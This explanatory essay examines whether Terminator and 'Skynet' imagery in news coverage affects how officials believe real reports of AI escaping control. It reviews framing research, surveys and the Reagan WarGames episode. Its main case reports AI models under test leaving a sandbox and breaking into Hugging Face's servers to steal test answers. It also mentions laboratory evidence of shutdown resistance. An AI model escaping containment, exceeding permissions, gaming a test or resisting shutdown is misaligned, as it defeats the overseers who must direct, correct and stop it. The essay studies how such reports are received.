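# Science-fiction imagery and the credibility of real reports of AI escaping control

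## What is being asked, and who holds which view

Journalists who report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has escaped its operators' control often compare the event to a film, usually *The Terminator*. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) is an Associated Press story that the magazine Fortune published on July 26, 2026. Its headline continues, "'Skynet Day' is now shorthand for OpenAI's agent going rogue". Skynet is the computer network in Cameron's film. Skynet Day was July 22, 2026, as news spread that AI models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. WTOP News published the same text under a milder headline, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), with no suggestion that anyone had ignored a warning.

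Ministers, legislators, military officers and their advisers learn of such events partly through the press, and many of them know the film. Comparing an event to the film might lead them to dismiss a true report as hype. It might instead help them grasp the danger immediately, draw their attention to the wrong danger, or have very little effect. People who have spent years warning about AI disagree about which of these happens, and most of them argue from experience rather than measurement.

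### Skynet and the terms of the dispute

In the films, the United States military gives Skynet control of its strategic defenses. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware on August 29, 1997. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. Skynet then wages war on the survivors with an army of machines and sends a cyborg in human form back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother.

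Film imagery here means words or pictures from science-fiction films, especially "Skynet" and "The Terminator", used in talk about real AI. An escape report is a factual report that an AI system acted outside the limits its operators had set, or beyond their control. Many such reports concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers test risky agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI described its sandbox as a "tightly controlled digital testing ground" with limited internet access. Loss of control is more serious than leaving a sandbox, because it means people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent can leave its sandbox without causing loss of control if somebody notices and cuts the connection.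 Comparing an escape to Skynet, which its operators fail to switch off, obscures this difference.

The last term is "framing", which Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman added that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. The July incident shows how much two frames can differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". This frames the problem as a breach, with a badly contained test as the likely cause and better containment as the remedy. The name "Skynet Day" frames the problem as a machine that turns on its makers, and the remedy as shutting the machine down or never having built it.

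His main illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One program had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it. When they described it as 400 people dead, 22 percent did. The facts stayed the same, so the experiment isolated the effect of the wording. This is rarely possible with escape reports, because the incidents that people describe with film imagery are likely to be the more dramatic ones, and a strong official reaction may be due entirely to the drama.

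### Three claims and the possibility of no effect

The discounting claim holds that film imagery makes officials less likely to believe a true escape report or take it seriously, because they reject the report along with a film they find silly. In JBizNews' *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentator who has been giving warnings for more than a decade recalls that the standard response was "science fiction", and in the next sentence speaks of a "Terminator-style scenario". The cryptographer Matthew Green showed the dismissive attitude when he divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people who had seen *Terminator* too many times. Green is not an official, and he was talking about a community and its forecasts, so his remark shows that the association can lower a speaker's standing, but not that it has ever led anyone to dismiss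 a report of an actual event.

The recognition claim is that film imagery lets officials grasp at once why an escape report is alarming. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, answered Green with an explanation that supports this claim. People judge a new problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are almost no historical examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and laypeople both turn to fictional ones. Drezner was surprised that *Terminator* analogies did not turn up more often. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used fiction this way to convey that the event was extraordinary. He also plainly stated the models' actual motive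 for breaking out, which was to steal the answers to a test.

The misdirection claim is that the film has an effect but not a useful one, because its imagery leads people to judge a report by its likeness to the film and so to fear or dismiss the wrong thing. The computer scientist Cal Newport reassured his readers about the July incident by writing that "AIs aren't going rogue" and that Skynet "isn't about to gain sentience". He had better reasons for calm, since the test was meant to measure skill at breaking into systems and he attributed the escape to careless safeguards at OpenAI. But sentience was not the issue, and one of his readers replied that a highly competent system narrowly pursuing the goal it has been given can be extremely dangerous without any malicious intent.

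Science-fiction imagery can also direct alarm at something other than AI escaping control. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for weapons that can make and carry out life-and-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Cameron himself named the weaponization of AI as the biggest danger in a 2023 interview. These are serious worries about what commanders may delegate to a machine. A software agent that exceeds its permissions during a test is a different problem, but an official who hears "Terminator" may well think of the weapons.

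It is also possible that the imagery has little effect. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, because they bring ideas they already hold. For example, a defense official who has followed computer security for twenty years may skip a paragraph about Skynet.

Each possibility would leave different traces.

| If this is right | Officials' words | Officials' acts |
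|---|---|---|
| Discounting claim | They give "science fiction" as a reason for not looking into a report; advisers admit to dropping the subject for fear of ridicule | They respond later or less to a report that came with film imagery than to a similar one in plain technical language |
| Recognition claim | They use the film to name the right feature: a system went past its limits and people had trouble stopping it | They ask for a briefing, for the logs or for a means of shutdown soon after meeting the comparison |
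| Misdirection claim | They ask whether the system is conscious, hostile or armed, and relax on hearing that it is not | They write rules for robots or nuclear launch and leave test environments, stolen passwords and monitoring as they were |
| No effect | They discuss the damage, the victim and the company; the film comes up as a joke or not at all | Their response follows the severity of the event and the credibility of whoever reported it, with or without the imagery |

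Officials' actions are better evidence than their words, since an official can joke about Skynet and still order an inquiry. But even actions are hard to interpret when there are several reasons for doubt at once. HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă* put "Skynet Day" and "suspicions about OpenAI" in the same headline, and reported that an alternative hypothesis about the incident was circulating, particularly among specialists in computer science and security. A Romanian official who read the story and dismissed it could have been reacting to the film or to the distrust of the company. The claims are also compatible, since the same person may pay attention because of Skynet and then ask only about killer robots.

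### The quarrel over the comparison

Many of the people who most want officials to worry about AI have also tried hardest to keep the Terminator out of the discussion. One example is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, complained in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that the image leads people to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when actual systems have no malevolence or human intent. She does not object to fiction itself, and her institute runs competitions for more hopeful stories about AI, reasoning that people cannot mitigate risks they cannot imagine.

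Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expressed the same annoyance in a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, criticizing journalists who insist on "putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article". He had already objected on grounds of method in 2007, to a mistake he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. A novelist or screenwriter has to commit to one line of events and cannot write "I don't know" or attach probabilities. Somebody who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has therefore picked one very specific future out of a vast number, without evidence for choosing it. The discussion then turns to whether that story will come true, and nobody asks what other kinds of machine mind people might build. Yudkowsky thinks that viewers treat the film like a historical precedent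 even though they don't believe it, and that this is enough to distort their judgment.

His argument is sound as a rule for forecasting. It applies less well to an escape report, which describes something that has already happened. Someone who compares the July incident with Skynet has real evidence to reason from, including logs and a victim, so at worst the comparison summarizes that evidence badly. The danger is that listeners will then use the film's plot to predict what happens next.

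skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the opposite side and defended the comparison to *Terminator*. The post responds to a 2021 podcast in which the host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories of robots who come to loathe humanity had damaged the work on it. skluug would have said yes, except for the time travel. skluug argues that the case for concern needs only two premises, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. The film has the same premises, which in skluug's view is why it makes sense to its audience.

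From there, skluug argues that speakers who deny the likeness because it sounds foolish are managing their audience instead of saying what they believe. Skluug adds that the tactic fails anyway, because a speaker who says "not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines exterminating humanity leaves the audience wondering whether it has misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Entman reports a related observation by the sociologist William Gamson that once a term has become accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood at all.

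skluug's best example of fiction helping is asteroid defense. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet struck Jupiter, how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and how the search for dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. It is a weaker example than it looks. The comet came first and was on the news, so nobody can tell how much the films added, and Ord himself was not optimistic that other causes could repeat the success. There is also the matter of audience. A podcast guest has an hour to say which parts of the film to ignore; an adviser with two minutes of a minister's time may get no further than the name.

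Critics of the idea of extinction by AI object to the imagery for another reason, that it helps AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinizes automated decision-making, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives rely on "the popular images of Terminator and The Matrix" more than on facts. In his account, whereas tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on present harm, AI companies advertise a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they make. He points to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated an open letter's warning of extinction, seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and months later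 pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events but does not show that one caused the next. The evidence that films played a role is even weaker, since the letter that von der Leyen echoed compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war and mentioned no film. But if he is right, the imagery influences officials too strongly, which is the opposite of what Piper feared and a possibility the other camps overlook. He and Javorsky both think the imagery misdirects attention, but she thinks it draws attention away from how real AI systems might fail or be steered well, while he thinks it draws attention away from the harm that companies are doing now.

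Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a scholarly version of the critics' case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature that was full of bold claims with little support, mostly portrayed AI as human-like, and seldom discussed infrastructure or corporate power. They searched for papers in September 2024, so the review predates the escape reports of 2025 and 2026. Their central complaint, that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, does not apply to a break-in that both the attacker's owner and the victim have confirmed.

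### How far the likeness goes

Real incidents most resemble Skynet when an AI pursues a goal past the limits that people set. In July the models were taking a test, and by Willison's account they left the sandbox because the answers were outside it. Newport would object that the test required them to break into computers. It did, but the task did not include Hugging Face's servers, and the network restrictions were there to keep the models in.

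Resistance to shutdown is central to the film's plot, since Skynet attacks when its operators try to turn it off. Evidence of similar behavior in real systems comes mainly from laboratory tests in which researchers set up the situation themselves. Newport's account of the July incident includes no resistance to shutdown. A headline writer who invokes Skynet for a report of a break-in may therefore be adding resistance that the report doesn't describe.

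Critics of the Terminator comparison are wrong about the difference people cite most often, which is malice. Piper spoke of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity", and Harris of machines that become spontaneously malicious. But skluug checked the dialogue and found that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" in the first film and fights back in the second when its operators try to pull the plug. That is self-preservation, which is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and to remove obstacles. This supports skluug's view that the comparison is accurate, but it weakens the case for using it to communicate, because if Piper and Harris, who discuss the subject professionally, remember hatred that is not there, a busy official probably will too.

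Consciousness is a real difference between the films and the reports. Skynet "becomes self-aware", and the disaster follows. A real agent can exceed its permissions whether or not it is conscious, and investigators can close the gap in the sandbox without settling that question. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they reviewed, like the films, tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states.

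The film differs most plainly from the real incidents in its robot bodies and sudden world war. AI agents act through software, using stolen passwords and flaws in other people's code, so an official who watches for armed machines is looking for the wrong thing. skluug concedes that the film also shows a roughly fair fight, whereas people might have no chance to fight a system far more capable than they are, which would make the real danger "worse than Terminator". Some researchers expect slower failures, in which people come to depend on systems that serve them less and less well. The incidents so far have been local, and somebody detected them. The film's similarities to them are mostly in a few lines of dialogue, and most of its imagery does not apply.

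### Why it matters whether officials believe the reports

Bareis and colleagues observe that plausibility grants or removes political legitimacy, and that regulators attend to the futures they find believable. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems we would rather have than our actual ones. An official who regards an escape report as a wishful worry has no reason to spend money or political capital on it. In *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien asked what the July incident might change. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the field, said that it should serve as a "wake-up call". Nate Soares, who is also prominent for his warnings, said that a lot can change once the national security community notices a serious threat. He hoped this incident would get that community's attention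 but was not sure it would.

Whether officials believe a report matters most where one country cannot solve the problem alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that stopping rogue AI in one place would not stop it globally, and called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development through control of the chips that power it. Few governments would go that far, but any agreement between states, even a modest promise to tell one another about incidents, requires each of them to accept some burden or scrutiny. A government has no reason to seek an agreement because of a report it does not believe. Belief is far from sufficient, though, since a government may still decline because it fears a rival will cheat or hopes to get ahead.

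## What media research has measured

Emilia Javorsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky complain that journalists put the Terminator on every article about AI, which could be checked by counting articles. Establishing whether the Terminator does any harm there is harder, because it takes an experiment in which similar people read the same thing with and without the Terminator and then answer the same questions. Communication researchers and political scientists have done a fair amount of counting and a few such experiments. But they have worked with news archives, students and paid survey panels, and have mostly asked people how they feel about AI, so applying their results to a minister reading an escape report requires inference.

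### How often AI news mentions a film

For her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) counted references to fictional AI in American news from January 2007 to December 2017. She searched a news database for items with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening and found 632 from The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN. She drew one in ten at random, for a sample of 64 items, 37 of them from the Times.

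She then marked each item for eight frames that scholars use to study science news. In the social progress frame, a technology solves problems and improves lives. In the Pandora's box frame, which researchers also call "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", it gets out of control and leads to disaster, as with Skynet. An item could carry several frames, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

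| What the item contained | Items out of 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | 43 | 67% |
| Pandora's box | 21 | 33% |
| Conflict and strategy (who is ahead in the race) | 20 | 31% |
| Economic development | 15 | 23% |
| Scientific uncertainty | 12 | 19% |
| Morality and ethics | 8 | 13% |
| Public accountability | 5 | 8% |
| Middle way | 2 | 3% |
| A named fictional AI, under any frame | 9 | 14% |

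The thesis prints 57 percent for social progress, but 43 items out of 64 is 67 percent.

About one in seven articles on AI in these outlets therefore mentioned a fictional machine. The *Terminator* films came up four times and HAL, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, three times. Journalists mentioned HAL when writing about machines that talk or think like people, and the Terminator when writing about autonomous weapons, as in a Times article of August 2015 about a possible "'Terminator'-like battlefield". General Selva's "Terminator conundrum" is another of Obozintsev's examples. According to the misdirection claim, the film's association with weapons draws attention away from software. That association was already present in the news of that decade. Five of the nine items with a fictional AI used the Pandora's box frame, compared with 16 of the other 55. This is the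 expected pattern, but nine items is a very small sample.

The one-third figure for the Pandora's box frame is uncertain. A second person coded a fifth of the sample again, and the two coders agreed so weakly on that frame that Obozintsev acknowledges their agreement may be due to chance. However, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) also found the frame in a third of stories (33 percent) in later news coverage, from March to October 2020, and found the social progress frame in 55 percent. This gives the earlier figure some support, but the two studies are not fully independent because Brewer supervised Obozintsev's thesis.

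In a 2019 analysis of AI coverage in five American newspapers, Chuan and colleagues also found more discussion of benefits than of risks. The most common risks were misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, lost privacy and the technology's own shortcomings. Brewer and colleagues note that threats to human existence also appeared in that coverage, but less often than these five. Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort thousands of stories that The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between 2010 and 2021. Over those years, journalists wrote less about AI as a research subject or a topic of science fiction and more about its economic, social and political effects, and stories about its risks became more common.

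Javorsky's memory of a Terminator in every article concerns coverage of her own institute, which attracts the image because its work is to warn about AI. Yudkowsky was complaining about pictures, while Obozintsev studied the words of articles and transcripts. People who find an image irritating also remember the articles that had it. The counts do not refute either Javorsky or Yudkowsky, but they make it unlikely that the ordinary reader of AI news was constantly seeing references to Skynet. All of these counts end before the escape reports of 2025 and 2026, which first gave journalists real events to compare with science fiction, so they do not show how often journalists made that comparison.

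### Skynet in a survey

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested film imagery directly in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020, the National Opinion Research Center surveyed 1,936 American adults from its national panel. The researchers gave everyone a one-sentence definition of AI, then randomly assigned each person to read nothing more, a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, one saying that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", or both sentences.

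A separate random draw decided which pictures participants saw. Some saw no pictures, some saw an Amazon Echo speaker and Apple's Siri logo, and others saw two friendly-looking household robots. The remaining 548 people saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made sixteen groups of about 120 people each. All participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on the ban and averaged the three into a score from 0, strongly against AI, to 4, strongly for it.

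The sentences made a small difference. People who read the hopeful one averaged 2.59 and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither group differed detectably from people who read no sentence, who averaged 2.50. Averaged over all four texts, the pictures made no detectable difference (p = .25, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time). This average can hide an effect that a picture has alongside only some of the texts.

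Something like that seems to have happened, because the combination of text and picture affected people's scores (p = .01), though it explained only about one percent of the variation. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening sentence beside the film villains.

That gap of nearly half a point reflects more than the effect of Skynet, because the two groups read opposite sentences as well as seeing different pictures. The sentences account for 0.18 of it, the average difference between their readers across all the pictures. The other 0.30 comes from how the pictures and sentences were paired. The group that saw the villains scored 0.19 below the average for the frightening sentence, and the group that saw the household gadgets scored 0.11 above the average for the hopeful one.

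The villains' effect is probably even smaller than 0.19. That figure comes from the lowest of sixteen small groups, and by a rough calculation, luck alone would put the lowest about 0.15 below the middle even if all the groups had the same opinion. A cleaner test would compare people who read the frightening sentence with a picture of the villains to people who read it with no picture, in groups chosen before anyone had seen the results.

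The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Support for AI was lowest when the frightening sentence appeared with Skynet imagery. If Skynet made the warning look silly, support should have been higher than with the sentence alone. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure how to interpret the pictures alone, and that a sentence with the same message made the meaning clear. A news story about an escaped agent under a "Skynet" headline makes the same kind of pairing. These results therefore show no sign that film imagery leads the public to discount warnings, and a faint sign that it adds to alarm.

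The survey supports only a weak conclusion. Respondents saw a sentence and some pictures once, and the Skynet logo may mean nothing to people who have not watched the Terminator films closely. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when respondents had much less real AI to think about.

### People who have seen all the films

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* drew on interviews with the campaigners. Both sides assumed that the films influenced the public, so in 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied the public in an experiment. They described it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general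 readers.

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half were asked about the films first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. In the sample as a whole, neither the label nor asking about films first made a significant difference.

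Heavy viewers of science fiction were the exception. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and more still if they were asked about films first. The summary in Good Authority describes this effect as strong, without giving its size, and reports it only for the most devoted viewers. The evidence that asking about films first increased opposition is more convincing than the evidence that heavy viewing did, because the researchers chose at random who got those questions first. Viewing habits were not randomly assigned, and heavy viewers may differ from others in ways unrelated to film. They are also a small part of any sample, which makes their averages less reliable.

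Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views in their own words. Respondents gave moral and tactical reasons for keeping people in charge of decisions to kill, and few mentioned science fiction. The researchers concluded that the public's dislike of these weapons comes mainly from the weapons themselves. Opponents of a ban who dismiss public concern as a product of films are therefore probably wrong about most people. Among officials, the effect of film imagery may vary from person to person, so a defense minister who loves science fiction may respond to "Skynet" differently from the rest of the cabinet.

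It is unclear which way such a minister would lean. Brewer and colleagues surveyed their panel more than once during 2020 and found that the link between science-fiction viewing and changes in support for AI depended on people's other habits, such as how much they followed technology news. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images and found that science-fiction viewing predicted support for them. Perhaps fans like new technology in general but not armed machines, because the films warned them about those. That would be a version of the misdirection claim, but these are correlations from different surveys, and other explanations would also fit.

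A label or a reminder may do so little partly because people already have the films in mind. Obozintsev followed her count with an experiment on 176 students. She made four versions of a Times article about emotion-recognition software, describing its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. The dangers were mundane, such as insurers raising fees for customers who showed signs of depression. The version students read made no difference to how worried or afraid they felt, how safe they thought AI was, or whether they feared that it could threaten the human race. The only effect was on hope and enthusiasm, which were higher among students who read about both benefits and dangers (p = .03). She tested so many outcomes that this result may well be due to chance.

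Obozintsev also asked the students what came to mind when they heard about AI. Most wrote about a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies." She suggests that the article's dangers added nothing because the students had already thought of worse ones. If officials are like the students, a headline with "Skynet" in it only reminds them of something they already had in mind, and leaving the word out of a briefing does not stop them from thinking of the film. This is the best argument in the research that the imagery changes little.

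### Showing people the story

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) gave people enough of a story to become involved in it, whereas a label, a logo or a question about which films somebody has seen takes a few seconds. They studied dystopian fiction in which a cruel elite rules and the heroes rebel, which had nothing to do with AI. They ran three experiments, the first with 272 adults recruited online and the others with about 700 people of college age. In each experiment, one group read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, while a control group answered the questions without seeing anything. The questions asked how far various actions are justified against an unjust government, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

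| Action against an unjust government | Control group | *Hunger Games* group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damage to property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

These are averages for the 550 people in the two groups across all three experiments. The differences are modest, but all except the one for civil disobedience are larger than chance would easily produce. A second story, *Divergent*, had a similar effect on attitudes to violence in the first experiment. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films did not, so the politics of a story seems to matter more than the fighting.

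In the third experiment, another group read and watched real news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, with tear gas, water cannons and injured demonstrators. Jones and Paris wrote in Good Authority that the news had little effect on attitudes, whereas the fiction again made people more willing to justify violence. If fiction can influence people when true reports of similar events do not, that matters a great deal for reports of AI escape. The tables in their appendix make the finding look less secure. On violent protest, the group that saw *The Hunger Games* averaged 30, the control group, which saw nothing, 25, and the news group 23. Only the difference between the fiction and news groups is statistically significant by the usual test, partly because the news group scored slightly below the control group.

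The story changed people's views of what one may do about injustice, but it did not change their trust in politicians, which Jones and Paris point out dark fiction was conventionally expected to destroy. If *The Terminator* works in the same way, it would have less influence on whether an official believes a report than on the remedy that first comes to mind, such as pulling the plug or fighting the machine. This is a guess by analogy. None of these experiments tested whether reading a film's name in a headline, perhaps thirty years after seeing it, is enough to remind people of what the film taught them.

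### Warnings without the films

Experiments on plain warnings measure how much the facts in a text affect readers by themselves, which provides a baseline for judging the effect of imagery. In the survey by Bingaman and colleagues, a single frightening sentence had almost no effect. In May 2024 a different team ran an experiment with 3,165 respondents, published in Science Communication in 2025, that used mock news articles of about 400 words. Some respondents read about AI's predicted benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and schools, some read about its predicted harms in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

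The gloomy article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 on a seven-point scale, while the cheerful article raised them by 0.40. The gloomy article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, which the cheerful article did not change. These results call for caution because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample. Still, 0.80 is a large effect for a few minutes' reading, and the article described surveillance and badly taught pupils without mentioning AI escaping control.

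*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of wording from the effect of content. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were a person. This is largely what Javorsky objects to in the Terminator image, which gives a computer program a scheming mind. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited each set of pages into an anthropomorphic version and a plainer one. For example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands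 the mechanisms behind them.

Participants answered questions before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues compared the changes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor states how many times more probable the data are if there was an effect than if there was none, or the reverse. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. When the researchers pooled the results for the two kinds of system, the evidence favored no difference between the versions on twelve of the thirteen measures, including fear of losing control over AI. It was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers.

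A fifth group, of 97 people, read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. These readers did become more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a real change, and less confident in safety testing, with a factor of 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about losing control of AI, the question closest to an escape report.

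That last result is weak evidence either way. The researchers used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the statements themselves may explain some of the change, or the lack of it. The result on safety testing has the same problem. The result on society as a whole does not, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of similar people who had read something else. People who have just read about catastrophe can also guess what the researchers hope to see.

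Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to what a text says about AI than to its style. If film imagery is a matter of style, their experiment suggests that an official's reaction to an escape report will depend more on what the agent did than on the imagery. The analogy is limited, because "Skynet" brings a plot with it, unlike a verb such as "think". There was also a hint that alarm can influence language, since people used more anthropomorphic language to describe a conversation with a chatbot after reading the Doomsday packet. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

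*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a further experiment, with 10,800 people, that tested Nicolas Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of extinction makes discrimination and deepfakes look small. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The result counts against one form of the misdirection claim, in which a dramatic danger makes people worry less about an ordinary one. It does not address another form, in which people worry about present harms as much as ever but misunderstand a particular incident. For example, an official who hears of an escaped agent could ask about robots when the problem was a stolen password.

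Hoes announced the result online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding but called the phrase "beyond obnoxious". The phrase is a small example of science-fictionalization, which means treating a real issue as fantasy, so that people lose standing by taking it seriously. Hoes did this without referring to a film, and while reporting that the warnings were harmless. Advocates who avoid Terminator imagery cannot stop other people from calling their concerns science fiction.

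People can also accept a warning and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not kept the public engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. This does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who asked whether one worry drives out another. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what gets people to act, which is what matters when an official receives a report.

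### What a questionnaire cannot show about officials

These researchers asked people about weapons, rebellion, the effects of AI on society and their support for AI. None of them gave people an escape report and asked whether they believed it. Someone can turn against AI after seeing Skynet and still think the story about Hugging Face is hype, or believe the story and still support AI. The discounting claim is about belief, so it could be true without changing any of the scores above. Research on false alarms deals with belief in warnings much more directly.

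None of the experiments set out to sample officials. Bingaman and colleagues explain that media frames are influential partly because most people have little first-hand knowledge of a new technology, so they adopt an interpretation from the news. A national security adviser can ask the intelligence agencies or call the company and should be harder to sway, but a junior minister with many responsibilities besides AI may be no better informed than the people in the survey.

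Embarrassment is a bigger problem in applying these results to government. Someone answering an anonymous questionnaire at home risks no embarrassment by taking Skynet seriously, but an adviser who brings up an escaped AI in a meeting may expect a laugh, and may keep quiet despite believing the report. This "giggle factor" depends on an audience. If film imagery reduces credibility in this way, a private survey would find no effect even if the effect in a ministry was large. The weak results for Skynet's logo and for the words "killer robots" are therefore poorer evidence against the discounting claim than they seem.

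A direct test would be simple to design, but finding enough participants would be hard. Researchers could give civil servants and legislators' staff the same accurate account of an agent that left its sandbox, under either a plain headline or a "Skynet" headline. They would ask participants how likely the account was to be true and whether they would request a briefing, with half of them answering in front of colleagues. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the difference between the two sentences in the 2020 survey, the researchers would need about 540 people for each headline.

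## Two presidents and two films: WarGames in 1983 and Mission: Impossible in 2023

No historical case is a controlled test of this kind, but in some cases the person who saw the film had the power to act on it. The best evidence for the recognition claim, that film imagery lets officials grasp a danger at once, is what Ronald Reagan did after watching *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager has his computer dial telephone numbers to find other computers, and he gets into one at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States. He thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

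### A question and an answer

Kaplan (2016) reconstructed the events from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library for a New York Times article, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*. Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and told them the plot at length, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

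The smiles were an example of the giggle factor. Reagan could ignore them because he was president, and Vessey had to find him an answer. An assistant secretary who described the same film to the same people might not have gotten an answer.

Reagan saw *WarGames* partly through luck. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan, an old friend of his parents. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers that she was the first to ask whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that he had made a free payphone call with the ring from a soda can, as the hero does in the film.

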